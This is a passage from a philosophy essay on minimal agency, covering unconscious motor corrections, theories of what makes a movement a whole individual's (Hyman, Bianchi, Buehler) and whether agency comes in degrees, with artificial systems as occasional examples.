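None of these solutions requires that an intention specify every detail of a movement. An intention to pick up a cup doesn't specify the force or the angle of the wrist. It makes some movements more likely than others, probably by directing attention to the cup, and the motor system determines the details. This helps with Aguilar's worry that, on Bishop's theory, an intention precise enough to identify a movement leaves no room for corrections. The intention can stay vague because a motor representation specifies the movement precisely and changes as the cup moves.

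### Correcting a line without noticing

*Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects* (Fourneret and Jeannerod, 1998) provides the best-known evidence that people are largely unaware of these details. People drew lines straight ahead on a tablet with a stylus. A mirror hid the hand and reflected the line from a computer screen. On some trials the computer made the line veer to the left or right by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees. People consistently moved the hand in the opposite direction, which was necessary to make the line look straight.

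After each trial, participants said which way they thought their hand had gone. On the distorted trials they greatly underestimated how far it had strayed from straight ahead. Nine of them got the direction wrong, and four got it right. In a second session they answered by drawing the direction with their eyes closed, in case the difficulty was putting it into words, and they again did poorly. Fourneret and Jeannerod suggest that people are not aware of the signals their own movements generate.

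Later work makes that conclusion look too strong. Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, had 31 people steer a cursor to a target with a joystick, and rotated its path on 79 percent of trials. The rotation averaged about 20 degrees, a size chosen so that people would miss some of the changes. Participants reported 67 percent of the rotations, and also reported one on 17 percent of the trials that had none. They reached the target whether or not they noticed a change. But when they missed one, the further the cursor had strayed, the less confident they were in their answer. So some information about the error reached their judgment even when they reported no change.

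There is probably no fixed size at which people begin to notice a distortion. *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation* describes a tracking task in which people noticed a 60-degree rotation but couldn't tell a 20-degree rotation from none, even though it changed how they moved. Fourneret and Jeannerod also asked a different question from Pereira and colleagues, and people can sense that something was off without knowing where their hand went.

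Both experiments show that a person can control a movement without knowing how she is making it, but not that she can do so without an intention, since every participant had an aim. Davidson could say that a woman who unknowingly moves her hand to the left is intentionally drawing a line, and that the movement and the drawing are the same event. The evidence is a stronger objection to the view that each correction must be conscious to be part of what the person does.

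### Rowlands's deeds

Mark Rowlands classes such corrections as pre-intentional acts, or deeds, which are adjustments below the level of intention that help to carry out an intention. For example, a fielder trying to catch a fast ball spreads his fingers and points them up or down without deciding to. Rowlands also counts the pianist's finger movements as deeds.

Another of his examples comes from Alfred Yarbus, who recorded people's eye movements as they looked at a painting of a visitor arriving in a room. When asked to judge the ages of the people in the painting, viewers looked mostly at faces, and other tasks produced other patterns. They intended to do the task but didn't decide where to move their eyes. Burge would say that these eye movements belong to the visual system and not to the person, so a movement may serve someone's intention without being her own.

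Rowlands's main claim is that deeds are themselves representational. On his view, the position of the fielder's fingers carries information about the ball, has the function of tracking it and can misrepresent it. Gallagher (2015), in *Re-presenting representations*, objects that a representation must be able to stand in for something absent, as a map does when we plan a journey at home. He argues that the fingers can't do this, because without the ball and the game the same hand movement is no longer part of catching anything. Gallagher thinks we can explain the catch by the continuous interaction between the fielder's body and the ball's path. The hand's shape reflects the ball's, but only an observer treats this as information.

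Rowlands answers that a representation is independent enough of the ball if it can misrepresent it. If the fielder points his fingers up when they should go down, they no longer match what they were supposed to track. Gallagher replies that people can also imagine a catch while sitting in a chair, without getting anything wrong. Independence from the ball must therefore involve more than error.

Gallagher seems right about the fingers, but his objection is much weaker against motor representations, which are states of the motor system and not movements of the hand. Imagining an action involves many of the same processes as performing it, and takes about as long, which suggests that some of these states can occur when there is nothing to catch. Gallagher could say that a process changes its nature once it stops controlling a movement. He would still have to explain why a cook's grip on a frying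 pan depends on what the cook will do with the pan later, since the body can't yet interact with that future use.

### Motor control with no intention above it

Deeds always serve an intention, and so do the corrections in the drawing experiment. Movements that nothing above the motor level prompts are harder cases. Pacherie draws on a model by the psychologist Tim Shallice to explain how they start. Surroundings activate several motor programs at once, and without a proximal intention to favor one of them, the most strongly activated program runs. There is some evidence that surroundings activate motor programs. Seeing a hammer prepares the usual grip, so people are slower when they have to hold it in an unusual way. Similarly, a man who came for scissors could start brushing his teeth at the sight of a familiar sink and toothbrush.

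This explains how he can brush his teeth skillfully without intending to, but not why the brushing is *his*. Stephen Butterfill's lecture slides *the interface problem* describe G.C., a patient with anarchic hand syndrome whose right hand often carried out complex activities he had not willed. Such movements must be under fairly good motor control, so on Pacherie's definition they seem to be actions in the minimal sense. Yet we would hesitate to say that the patient is doing these things. Motor representations can therefore give a movement a purpose without making it an action of the whole person, and Butterfill and Sinigaglia claim only that they give it a purpose.

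Pacherie can distinguish the two cases by how much control each person has. When the man notices what he is doing, he can form a proximal intention to go on or to stop, and his hand will move or stop accordingly. The patient's hand may carry on even when she intends to stop. But as Douskos pointed out against Steward, we can also control our breathing in the way the man controls his hand.

The problem with the patient's hand also can't be simply that it acts against her intention. In the pointing experiment, people's hands went to a target they had agreed not to follow, and we would naturally say they pointed at it by mistake. Their intention to stop came too late for that one movement, but their intentions normally control what their hands do. The patient's intentions may fail to control her hand however much time she has.

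## What makes a movement the whole individual's

The anarchic hand shows that good motor control isn't enough to make a movement the whole person's. Theories of minimal agency differ on what else is needed.

### Hyman's integrated systems

John Hyman models the agency of a whole human being on that of an institution. A university awards degrees through the joint work of its professors, exam boards and offices, none of which can award one itself. Hyman thinks people act in much the same way. He writes that individual human agency is "always really collective agency", since a human being is a highly organized colony of cells. On this view, we don't have to find one special part, such as the will, that acts for all the others.

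According to Hyman, as Bianchi states his view, an action belongs to the whole person only when it results from the integrated operations of the person's cognitive and motor systems. For a spider, Hyman mentions the sensory system instead of the cognitive one. A spider needs both its senses and its legs to catch moving prey, because it has to fit its leg movements to what it senses, whereas a heartbeat doesn't depend on this kind of coordination.

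Many acts without intentions pass the test. A woman ducks because her visual system detects an approaching object and her motor system lowers her head. A man standing on a bus keeps adjusting his posture, using information about his balance that he never notices. More surprisingly, verbal tics pass too. A person with echolalia has to take in other people's words and form them again, which involves hearing, language and speech.

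Neurologists often describe such behavior as a complex reflex. UCI School of Social Sciences' *The will of the ball* (2025) mentions echolalia alongside utilization behavior, in which patients feel compelled to use an object in front of them even when doing so is inappropriate. People with Parkinson's disease grasp a moving ball better than a stationary one. A character based on the neurologist Oliver Sacks says that one patient who responds this way borrows "the will of the ball".

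Hyman's test can count these movements as the patient's own because it depends on which systems produce a movement, not on what triggers those systems. That seems right for catching a ball, which takes aim and timing. But an anarchic hand that undoes a button also relies on cooperation between vision and motor control. Hyman has explained in conversation that the cooperation must have the function of serving the ends of the organism as a whole, so he could say that the hand fails this requirement. But then it is hard to see how echolalia meets it. He could answer that the speech system has a useful function even when it malfunctions, but the same is true of the system that moves the hand.

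Hyman doesn't think an appeal to intention would help. Even if every human act were selfish, selfishness wouldn't be what makes something an act, and in the same way, an intention behind every act wouldn't show that intention makes it one. In a review of Hyman's 2015 book, *Action, Knowledge, and Will*, for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer suspects that Hyman dismisses intention too quickly. Some state in a spider might function as an intention even if the spider can't think of it as one. The reviewer also doubts that murmuring in one's sleep, another of Hyman's examples, is an action at all.

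### Mental arithmetic and the executive system

Bianchi objects that people can act without moving. Adding up a bill in one's head and working out that an argument fails are both things a person does, but neither seems to need the motor system.

Hyman could point to evidence that the motor system plays a part in thinking. When people imagine speaking, their speech muscles contract slightly, and people with Parkinson's disease are generally slow to imagine movements as well as to make them. Bianchi replies that this motor activity may be only a by-product of thought. Patients with apraxia, a disorder that makes it hard to plan movements and use objects, don't necessarily have trouble with concepts. In addition, most of the research concerns thoughts about actions, and a thought about justice has no obvious corresponding movement.

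If Hyman dropped the motor system from his account of mental action and required only integrated cognitive processes, far too much would count as something the person does. When a woman looks at a red cup, her visual system combines the cup's color and shape into a perception of one object, but *she* doesn't combine them. If a colleague's remark upsets her, she has to hear and interpret it, but becoming upset is something that happens to her. Hyman's original test has similar trouble with fear. Seeing a snake prepares her body for flight through both cognitive and motor processes, so the test implies that she produces this response herself.

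Bianchi's remedy is to propose that an action belongs to a human being as a whole when it results from the executive system's integration of the other systems. Psychologists use the term "executive functions" for processes that direct attention, hold information in mind, inhibit unwanted responses and switch between tasks. Someone adding up a bill has to remember the running total, ignore the conversation at the next table and call up the right procedure, but nobody needs to do this to see a cup as one object.

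Bianchi argues that most of Hyman's examples meet this criterion. A boxer who ducks a punch holds an image of her opponent in working memory, shuts out the noise of the crowd and suppresses the reflex to close her eyes. She needn't intend to duck or be conscious of ducking. Habitual and skilled actions also meet the criterion, because executive and automatic processes work together in them. Bianchi is less sure about talking in one's sleep, since it is an empirical question whether the executive system is involved. For uncontrolled acts in pathological states, he thinks the answer depends on the pathology.

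Many executive processes are unconscious, so Bianchi denies that he has brought back the will under another name. He also doesn't claim that all agency requires executive control. Birds and crocodilians seem to have something similar, but an anarchist commune may act as a group without any executive part, and he accepts that its agency would need a different account.

### Buehler's macaque

Bianchi draws on Denis Buehler's attempt to explain when the guidance of a movement belongs to the individual, which Frankfurt left unexplained. Buehler doesn't think a representation of a goal is enough. When someone reaches for an apple, her motor system represents how far each finger should bend, but these are the motor system's goals, not hers.

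Buehler, in *Guidance of Visual Attention*, describes a macaque searching bushes for raspberries. The macaque moves his attention from place to place until a bright object suddenly appears at the edge of his view and captures it. His attention shifts in both cases, but he guides it only while he is searching.

Psychologists distinguish two systems that direct visual attention. The exogenous system responds to whatever stands out, largely regardless of the individual's goals, and takes about 120 milliseconds. The endogenous system takes account of goals and expectations and needs about 300 milliseconds. Both influence a priority map, which ranks the locations in a scene, and attention goes to the location with the highest rank.

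Buehler (2023) explains in *Explicating agency* that the endogenous system can direct an individual's attention without the individual guiding it. If a person has often searched for green diamonds and now wants to find a red circle, green diamonds will still attract her attention. Her memory, which is part of the endogenous system, is interfering with her search. The exogenous system, on the other hand, can help her, as when she finds a green diamond among red ones sooner because it stands out.

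Something therefore has to bring these influences into line with the goal, and Buehler argues that the executive system does so. It keeps an image of the berry in the macaque's working memory, gives that image more influence on the priority map and suppresses distractions. He supports this with experiments on people:

- Vickery and Jiang varied how long people had to prepare for a search. They needed about 200 to 500 milliseconds to set up a target from an exact picture, and up to a second from a verbal description. These delays match the usual cost of switching tasks.
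- Olivers and Eimer had people remember a color while searching for a tilted line. A distractor in that color slowed the search by 30 milliseconds. When people couldn't predict whether the search or the memory test would come next, and so had to keep both tasks active, the delay rose to 65 milliseconds.
- Sawaki and Luck recorded brain activity while people held a color in memory. When an irrelevant item in that color appeared, they found a signal associated with inhibition, which suggests that the brain suppressed the item before attention could shift to it.
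- Han and Kim gave people another demanding task, such as counting backward, during a search. They searched more slowly and made more mistakes.

Searching engages the executive functions, and disrupting them disrupts the search. Buehler takes this to show that the executive functions are components of the capacity to guide attention and don't merely accompany it. One might object that damage to the visual cortex would disrupt a search too. Buehler replies that such damage would also affect passive shifts of attention, and that a person could still turn her attention to a place she remembered.

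This is good evidence about how people search. But one commentator on the paper objects that searchers don't really guide their attention even then, because it always goes to whatever ranks highest on the map. On this view, the executive system is like a mountain guide who only improves the odds of reaching the right summit, checks on arrival and sets off for another if it is the wrong one. The objection is weaker if we consider the search as a whole. A birder looking for a robin may glance at several red leaves, but she avoids places she has already checked and keeps going until she finds the bird. Frankfurt asked only for fairly effective correction, and a search can be effective even if many glances miss.

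Buehler expects the executive system to guide bodily movements too, but he has argued for this in detail only for visual attention. The evidence therefore supports Bianchi's treatment of mental action better than his treatment of ducking.

### Eight cases compared

The table compares Frankfurt's guidance, Steward's settling, Burge's primitive agency, Hyman's integration and the executive control that Bianchi and Buehler propose. "Yes" means the movement is the individual's own action under that theory. "Disputed" means the theory's verdict is unclear or its defenders disagree. Some verdicts follow from a theory's conditions even though its author doesn't discuss the case.

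| Case | Guidance | Settling | Primitive agency | Integration | Executive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee jerk | No | No | No | No | No |
| Pupil dilation | No | No | No | No | No |
| Blinking | No | No | No | Disputed | No |
| Ducking | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Idle tongue movement | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Spider's walk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
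| Physiotherapist moves a patient's arm | Disputed | Disputed | No | No | No |
| Chip makes an examinee's foot jiggle | Disputed | Disputed | No | No | No |

Blinking and ducking are hard to separate. If a ball flies toward a woman's face, her eyes close and her head goes down, and both movements protect her through a connection between what she sees and her muscles. Hyman says that reflexes aren't a person's actions, but his test doesn't explain why ducking passes and blinking fails. Bianchi can explain the difference, because he thinks a boxer's executive system inhibits closing the eyes.

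A boxer is a convenient example, though, because her executive system was already at work before the punch. Someone walking past a playground may duck a ball she has barely glimpsed. According to Buehler, executive inhibition takes about 500 to 750 milliseconds to establish full control, and the ball may well hit her before then. Executive processes already running might influence how she ducks, but they probably don't produce the movement. Her duck may be more like the blink than Bianchi allows.

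The other theories don't settle the matter. Her ducking may be over too soon for the corrections Frankfurt describes. It is useful and involves much of her body, as Burge requires, but he might compare it to a deer freezing in headlights. Steward could say either that the woman had no chance to do otherwise or that she still settled which way to duck.

No theory clearly classifies the reader's idle tongue movement, which has no obvious function or course to correct. It is also unclear whether his cognitive system is involved. His executive system is probably occupied with the book, so the movement looks more like something it has failed to stop than something it directs. The same may be true of the man who came for nail scissors and brushed his teeth, at least until he noticed. If so, requiring executive control would exclude some of the absent-minded behavior that a theory of minimal agency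 is supposed to explain.

Buehler is confident that a spider guides its legs when it walks toward prey, and that it doesn't guide them when they contract because it has touched something toxic. Yet nobody knows whether spiders can switch tasks, hold memories active and inhibit responses as primates do. He therefore conjectures that other animals have different "central structures" that coordinate their parts, and suggests that even the membrane of a single-celled organism might be one. This again raises Pollon's objection to Burge that the membrane controls much besides the cell's actions.

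The theories differ on the physiotherapist and chip cases over whether the individual must produce the movement or need only be able to stop it. The patient and the examinee could both intervene, which is a problem for some versions of guidance and settling. Burge, Hyman and Bianchi look for the source of the movement, which lies outside the individual in both cases. The chip is harder for Hyman because the examinee's thoughts affect what her foot does: the chip stays idle if she intends to keep her foot still. His requirement that the cooperation serve the whole organism helps here, since the arrangement does not have the function of serving her.

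### Can an answer avoid presupposing the agent?

Buehler (2022), in *Agential capacities*, criticizes philosophers who credit agents with a basic power to act. They can be sure that they are describing something the agent does, but they don't explain how this power relates to what happens in the brain and muscles. Causal theorists, by contrast, describe feedback mechanisms without explaining what makes one of them the agent's, and thermostats and hormone systems have feedback mechanisms too.

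Buehler tries to avoid both problems by asking how events that belong to whole individuals differ from events in their parts. Events that belong to the whole individual are typically connected to her beliefs, intentions and other central states, and they typically involve many parts of her working together. When someone walks, her posture, head and limbs are coordinated, but in a knee jerk or a spasm they usually aren't. The executive system helps to explain both features, and Buehler says it is the only known psychological structure that coordinates so many parts in light of the individual's goals.

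Critics suspect that this puts a smaller agent inside the larger one. The psychologist Alan Baddeley, who with Graham Hitch introduced a model of working memory with a "central executive" in 1974, later described that component as virtually "a little man in the head". He meant it as a placeholder for abilities that psychologists still had to explain. Buehler replies that psychologists can now identify each executive function by its speed, its limits and the errors it produces. Working memory, for instance, holds about four items. None of these functions can guide anything by itself, so none of them is a smaller agent.

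That answers the little-man objection, but Buehler still relies on the idea of the individual's goals. Finding berries has to be the macaque's goal, while bending a finger to a certain angle is only a goal of his motor system. If finding berries is the macaque's goal because his executive system pursues it, we can't explain why what that system does counts as his doing by saying that it pursues his goals.

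Buehler starts with clear cases of individuals guiding their attention and investigates what makes this possible. He treats the connection between the individual's guidance and what makes it possible as a brute empirical fact, and doesn't claim to reduce the agent to anything else. This is a reasonable way to learn about human guidance, but it helps less with tongue movements, where people disagree about whether there is any guidance to investigate.

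Hyman's test presupposes less, because "the ends of the organism as a whole" needn't refer to an agent's goals. A tree can have ends, such as staying alive, without acting as a person does. But blinking and fear responses serve the organism's ends too, which is part of the reason his test counts too many movements as the whole individual's.

Wayne Wu holds that acting requires attention to select among possibilities, and that this distinguishes action from reflex. Henry asks whether attending is itself an action or a reflex. If it is an action, another act of attention must come before it, and so on without end. If it is a reflex, the agent seems to contribute nothing. Buehler can avoid this dilemma as Frankfurt did, by denying that coordinating one's activities is normally a further act. On this view, when the executive system coordinates a search, that coordination is part of the individual's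 searching. The reply stops the regress, but it assumes that the system's coordination counts as the individual's.

### Does it need consciousness?

Steward thinks an agent must have some form of subjectivity, and Cohen thinks settling anything requires a conscious intention. Burge requires neither, since his example of an agent, the paramecium, doesn't even perceive. Buehler notes that philosophers sometimes treat consciousness as a third mark of what belongs to the whole individual. He sets it aside because he doesn't think describing what the executive system does could explain why anything is conscious.

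Buehler also rejects a more modest requirement that Zachary Irving proposes. Irving holds that a goal guides a person's attention only if she would feel distracted when her attention strayed from what she took to be relevant, and would therefore be disposed to correct it. This resembles Frankfurt's readiness to correct, but adds a feeling. Buehler thinks the executive system could bring a birder's attention back without her feeling anything in particular, but he does not argue for this at length.

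The experiments in which people corrected a hand movement without noticing give him some support. But the participants were all awake, so the results don't show that something with no consciousness at all could act.

Frankfurt's contrast between a spider walking and a spider moved by strings is more useful here. We can tell the two apart without knowing whether spiders are conscious, by looking at where the movements come from and how each spider responds when something gets in its way. Someone who thinks only a conscious being can act may say that neither spider acts, but would still have to explain what the walking spider is doing that the other isn't.

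## Whether agency comes in degrees

Theories about when a movement belongs to the whole individual agree on the knee jerk but disagree on ducking and idle tongue movements. Perhaps ducking and tongue movements are hard to classify because acting is a matter of degree. If so, a man who idly moves his tongue would be acting only a little, while a committee member who votes would be fully acting.

### Three senses of "degree"

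Someone who says that agency comes in degrees may mean only that agents have unequal abilities. A dog can do more than a spider, and an adult can do more than a baby. Nearly everyone accepts this. All four could still be agents in the same sense, just as the strong and weak players in a chess club are equally members.

The claim may instead be that the word "agent" has vague borders. No exact number of grains makes a heap, so some piles are neither clearly heaps nor clearly not. But a huge heap isn't more of a heap than a large one. Similarly, there could be borderline agents even if a person is no more an agent than a cat.

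The most controversial claim is that being an agent is itself a matter of degree, like being hot. This is different from the claim that agency has vague borders, and neither implies the other. Debt, for example, has a sharp border, since anyone who owes even a cent is in debt and anyone who owes nothing isn't, but some people are much deeper in debt than others.

Aguilar and Buckareff (2015), in *A Gradualist Metaphysics of Agency*, take a very inclusive view of this kind. In their example, you finish a meal, crave a beer and walk to the corner store, while your cat finds a comfortable place to wash its face. Both of you are also digesting. They count the walk and the grooming as intentional agency, and digestion as "a very modest species of (quasi-) agency". Burge, by contrast, denies that digesting is something an animal does at all. If digestion is slightly agential, pupil dilation presumably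 is too, and Frankfurt's contrast between what people do and what merely goes on in them becomes a difference of degree.

Philosophers can also grade agents by how close they come to an ideal. In *Bounded Agency*, Millgram (2019) describes much recent work as an attempt to characterize an agent that is "one-hundred-percent an agent", for example by being fully committed to its actions. Real people fall short of this ideal, and a spider would fall much further short. But that doesn't make the spider a defective person, and its walking may be as much its own as a person's walking is.

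### When it pays to treat something as an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what something will do by assigning it beliefs and desires. He used it to explain what it takes to have beliefs and desires. Steward, who rejects the approach, shows how someone could extend it to agency. Something would be an agent to the extent that asking what information and goals it has helps us predict its behavior.

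One can treat almost anything this way. Dennett imagines a lectern that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we knew that already. The strategy helps much more with a chess computer. Nobody can work out its next move from the currents in its circuits, but an opponent may predict it by supposing that the computer wants to capture her queen. Since the strategy can improve predictions by a little or a lot, this view draws no sharp line between agents and other things.

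However, the improvement seems to depend on who is predicting. A homeowner who knows nothing about thermostats can better predict what hers will do by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes it is at 18, but an electrician who understands the mechanism gains nothing from this. It would be odd if the thermostat were slightly an agent for the homeowner but not for the electrician. Dennett can reply that the strategy works because it picks out a real pattern in the thermostat's behavior, which is there whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions.

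Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, treats agency as a modeling choice rather than a property for scientists to discover. One of his examples is a slime mold, a single-celled organism that finds the shortest route through a maze to food. If researchers cut that route, it finds the second-best one. A control theorist can model this with equations in which the amount of living material in each of the mold's tubes moves toward a set value and evens out between neighboring tubes. This model requires only set values and feedback, which a thermostat also has. Cognitive scientists would probably deny that the mold is an agent, because it has no working memory and doesn't represent a goal.

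But the choice is partly empirical, because Hallgren also shows that cognitive scientists and developmental biologists make different predictions, which experiments can test. Cognitive scientists would expect the mold to learn nothing in one maze that helps it in the next, while developmental biologists expect it to adapt to new challenges in ways that simple feedback can't explain.

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers a related test, inspired by Dennett, of whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent. Such reasons can be stronger or weaker without the system being more or less of an agent, just as a detective can have strong or weak evidence of murder although the victim was either murdered or not. Differences in how useful the intentional strategy is imply differences in agency only if we accept Dennett's further claim that there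 is nothing more to having beliefs and desires than the strategy's working well, and extend that claim to agency.

### Measuring control

A more direct way to grade agents is to measure how well they control what they do. In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) holds that an agent has control to the extent that she would succeed in carrying out her plan across a suitable range of circumstances. One success proves little, as when Frankie, a hopeless batter, shuts his eyes, swings and hits a home run. To find out how much control he had, we would have to vary the case slightly, with a pitch an inch higher or one mile per hour faster, and count how often he would still hit a home run.

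He also gives the example of Bill, who aims a dart at the bullseye in 100 different circumstances. Bill hits it 11 times, comes within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. His control is therefore 0.11 for hitting the bullseye, 0.46 for coming within an inch and 0.82 for coming within five.

The result also depends on which circumstances we choose. Shepherd imagines someone whose success rate is 0.8 in one set of circumstances, 0.7 in another and 0.26 in a third. The sets might differ in how tired or anxious she is. If they are equally large, her average is about 0.59. Someone who succeeded at that rate in all three sets would have the same average, but a coach would train the two people very differently. Shepherd therefore rejects a single overall score and compares control to a "multi-dimensional histogram", a chart of success rates under many conditions.

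This makes Frankfurt's idea of guidance more precise, because success rates measure how effectively someone can correct a movement. But we can't use them to identify who is an agent. Shepherd accepts that a system can have control, in the engineering sense, without being an agent. He also counts only plans that belong to the agent and not to some part of her, such as her early visual system, so we must already know which plans are hers. A good thermostat might keep a room within a degree of its setting in 99 conditions out of 100. Its success rate would be far higher than Bill's at hitting the bullseye, but that wouldn't make it more of an agent than Bill.

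### Dung's five dimensions

The philosopher Leonard Dung also doubts that one number could capture the differences between agents. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung proposes five dimensions that together give each system a profile. The ratings in the table are for systems from the early 2020s.

| Dimension | What raises the score | Artificial systems |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states despite disturbances; at a higher level, choosing actions by the value of their likely outcomes | A chess engine has some; a pocket calculator has none |
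| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt; learning instead of relying on built-in knowledge | A game-playing system has some; a chatbot that waits for prompts lacks it |
| Efficacy | Changing the world without human help | A video-game character has a little, in a virtual world; a language model without tools has none |
| Planning | Having learned that some outcomes are worth reaching for what they lead to; planning further ahead | Systems trained by reinforcement learning have some |
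| Intentionality | Having beliefs; reflecting on one's reasons and endorsing or rejecting them | Some reinforcement learning systems might have the beliefs |

Researchers can test for most of these. To find out whether an animal chooses actions by the value of their outcomes, they can make an outcome worthless and see whether the animal keeps working for it, as moviegoers with a strong habit of eating popcorn kept eating it when it was stale.

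On this account, one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Otherwise the two can't be ranked by overall agency. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with her eyes, scores below a cat on efficacy and above it on intentionality, so neither has more agency than the other.

By Dung's criteria, a thermostat seems to have minimal goal-directedness, since it keeps returning a room to the same temperature despite drafts and open doors. It also scores higher on efficacy than a language model without tools, because it turns on the heat without anyone's help. A model that could run programs or operate laboratory equipment would easily outscore the thermostat.

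If a thermostat outscores a language model on some dimension of agency, that mostly reflects what the dimension measures and does little to refute the graded view. Efficacy, for example, concerns what a system can do without help. Dung concludes that people with locked-in syndrome have diminished agency. They can do much less than before, but it is hard to believe that they have become less fully agents. On efficacy, then, the profile supports only the uncontroversial claim that agents have unequal abilities. Planning and acting for reasons are better candidates for degrees of agency itself, because they concern how much of a creature's behavior comes from its own goals and not just from its present surroundings.

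A profile also describes a whole system, not its individual movements. A woman who scored as high as possible on every dimension would still kick when a doctor tapped her knee, and might turn her ring without noticing.

### Powers that a thing has or lacks

Steward thinks that below a certain line nothing acts at all. Her explanation in *Do Animals Have Free Will?* (The Philosophers' Magazine) begins with rusting iron. We could say that oxygen and water act on the iron, or just as well that the iron acts on them. She thinks neither description is better because none of these substances could have done anything else.

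She borrows the distinction between one-way and two-way powers from the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus. Copper sulfate has a one-way power to dissolve, because it must dissolve when it is in water under the right conditions. A woman who can raise her arm has a two-way power, because in exactly the same conditions she could also leave it down. Only things with two-way powers are agents in this sense, so a thermostat is not an agent, however well we can predict its behavior by attributing goals to it.

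A creature either has the option to refrain or doesn't, but it can have many such options or few. A dog may decide to urinate now or to chase a stick first. A spider probably has a much narrower choice, such as whether to build its web here or there.

In *Two-Way Powers as Derivative Powers*, Buckareff argues that treating two-way powers as basic prevents us from properly explaining what agents do by their reasons and commits us to substance dualism, the view that minds are things separate from bodies. Steward would find the charge of dualism especially unwelcome, since she blames our dualist heritage for the mistakes of the causal theory. If two-way powers derive from simpler ones, as the title suggests, a creature might acquire them gradually, and the line would be harder to draw.

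Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, propose a threshold for agency that takes no position on determinism. They are replying to Symons and Abumusab, who argued that studying language models in terms of dimensions and degrees of agency is more fruitful. In van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's model, what an agent does depends on what it has learned and achieved so far, how it can act, and its surroundings, and its actions then change all of these. An agent must also develop goals beyond those that nature or a designer gave it. For example, capuchin monkeys look for food by nature, but one that has learned from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone may start trying to crack open everything it finds.

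Single-celled organisms fail this test because their reactions to things such as light seem to depend on their kind and not on what each one has learned. The language models of the time also fail, because people still prescribed what they learned and how. However, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think one can make a case that the characters in Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, were genuine agents inside the simulation. A language model controlled each character, starting from a paragraph about its job, relationships and personality. The character's experiences went into a memory that shaped its later plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil doubt that the design would work in the open world, since even in Smallville the characters sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or invented events.

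That verdict is awkward for a threshold theory. If the same system can be an agent in a simple environment but not in a complicated one, agency seems to vary with the circumstances, as control does on Shepherd's account.

Their main argument for a threshold is that we treat agents differently from other things. People whose cat likes to push mugs off the table stop leaving them there, and people trust other people but merely rely on machines. This shows that we need to draw a line for some purposes, but not that agency itself has a threshold. Similarly, the law treats people very differently once they turn eighteen, though nobody thinks they change overnight.

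### Modeling what one might do

A threshold for agency would be less arbitrary if it marked the appearance of an ability that explained much else about agents. In *Agency as a functional kind*, Davoody Beni (2026) proposes the ability to make counterfactual models of what would happen if one took different actions. The definition covers both natural and artificial agents.

An earlier paper that Davoody Beni wrote with the neuroscientist Karl Friston gives some of the mathematics behind the idea. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, start from the free energy principle, which describes living things and other self-organizing systems as if they were minimizing a quantity F:

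F = −log P(o | m) + KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o, m)]

Here o is what the system observes, m is its model of the world, and s stands for the hidden causes of o. The first term is large when the model makes the observation improbable. The second measures the gap between the system's current estimate of the causes, Q(s), and the estimate that its model and the observation support. An overheated animal can close the gap by updating its estimate to register that it is hot. It can also move into the shade, so that its body temperature returns to what its model predicts.

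So far this concerns only the present. Some systems also predict the value of F that each of several possible actions would produce, and Beni and Friston attribute the fuller kind of agency only to these. A thermostat reacts to the temperature it registers now, whereas an animal that plans can compare walking to a rock with walking to a bush. Beni and Friston also call a system more agentic the further its model extends in time, so their account too combines a threshold with degrees.

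Thermostats are clearly below this threshold, but it is less clear what is above it. The forward model that helps a woman reach for a mug is a model of what would happen if she acted, though it covers only a fraction of a second. If such a model is enough, many animals that never plan a route may qualify. If it isn't, the definition needs to specify how far ahead a model must extend, and any particular cutoff would be hard to justify.

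### Drawing the line in evolution and childhood

A threshold for agency seems to imply that at some point in evolution an animal that could act had parents that couldn't. Childhood raises the same problem. A newborn closes her hand around a finger by reflex, and some months later she reaches for a toy on purpose, but no day in between looks like the day she became an agent.

Defenders of a threshold can reply that the threshold is vague. There was probably no first mammal, yet a horse is a mammal and a trout isn't. Steward's description of agency as an evolutionary innovation, found in creatures of "a certain degree and type of complexity", is compatible with this reply. The two-way powers she attributes to agents are harder to reconcile with it, since it doesn't seem vague whether a creature could have done otherwise in exactly the same conditions. She may have to say that the power appeared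 suddenly. That isn't absurd, because gradual changes can have sudden effects, as when steadily cooling water freezes. But the research on children that Steward cites doesn't show when the change happens, because it concerns children's concept of agency and not when they become agents.

A line between having none of something and having a little is easier to justify than one between having a little and having enough. Steward asks only whether a creature can settle anything, and Dung asks only whether it has any goals. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, however, need to say how much a creature must learn and how new its goals must be. For example, a monkey that starts cracking open unfamiliar objects may have a new goal, or it may just be looking for food in new places.

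### A threshold with degrees above it

The mixed view, on which there is a threshold for being an agent and degrees above it, is more common than the debate suggests. Even Dung holds that a system with no goals isn't an agent, so a robot that chose its movements at random wouldn't be one, however independently it moved. On one version of the mixed view, agency is like debt, in that there is a clear difference between having none and having some, but no limit to how much one can have. On another, the degrees are only differences in what agents can do. Either version allows Frankfurt to say that spiders and people both really act, although people can do far more.

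The mixed view still needs a suitable threshold. Thermostats would probably meet one natural threshold, which is having any goal at all. They would also meet Frankfurt's requirement of readiness to correct, since correcting is all a thermostat does. A better threshold may be having to reconcile conflicting goals, which a paramecium sometimes has to do and a thermostat never does. Steward also thinks that agency evolved in creatures with complex and sometimes competing goals. This threshold isn't arbitrary, because a system with only one goal has nothing to reconcile. But a heating system that balanced comfort against the price of electricity might also meet it, and anyone who finds that unacceptable will have to require something more, such as learning or a point of view.

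The man who moves his tongue while reading is far above the threshold for being an agent, wherever it is, so locating it won't settle whether his tongue movement is an action. Shepherd's success rates can't settle this either, because they measure how well a movement fits a plan, and the man may have no plan for his tongue.

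## What AI systems do without deliberating

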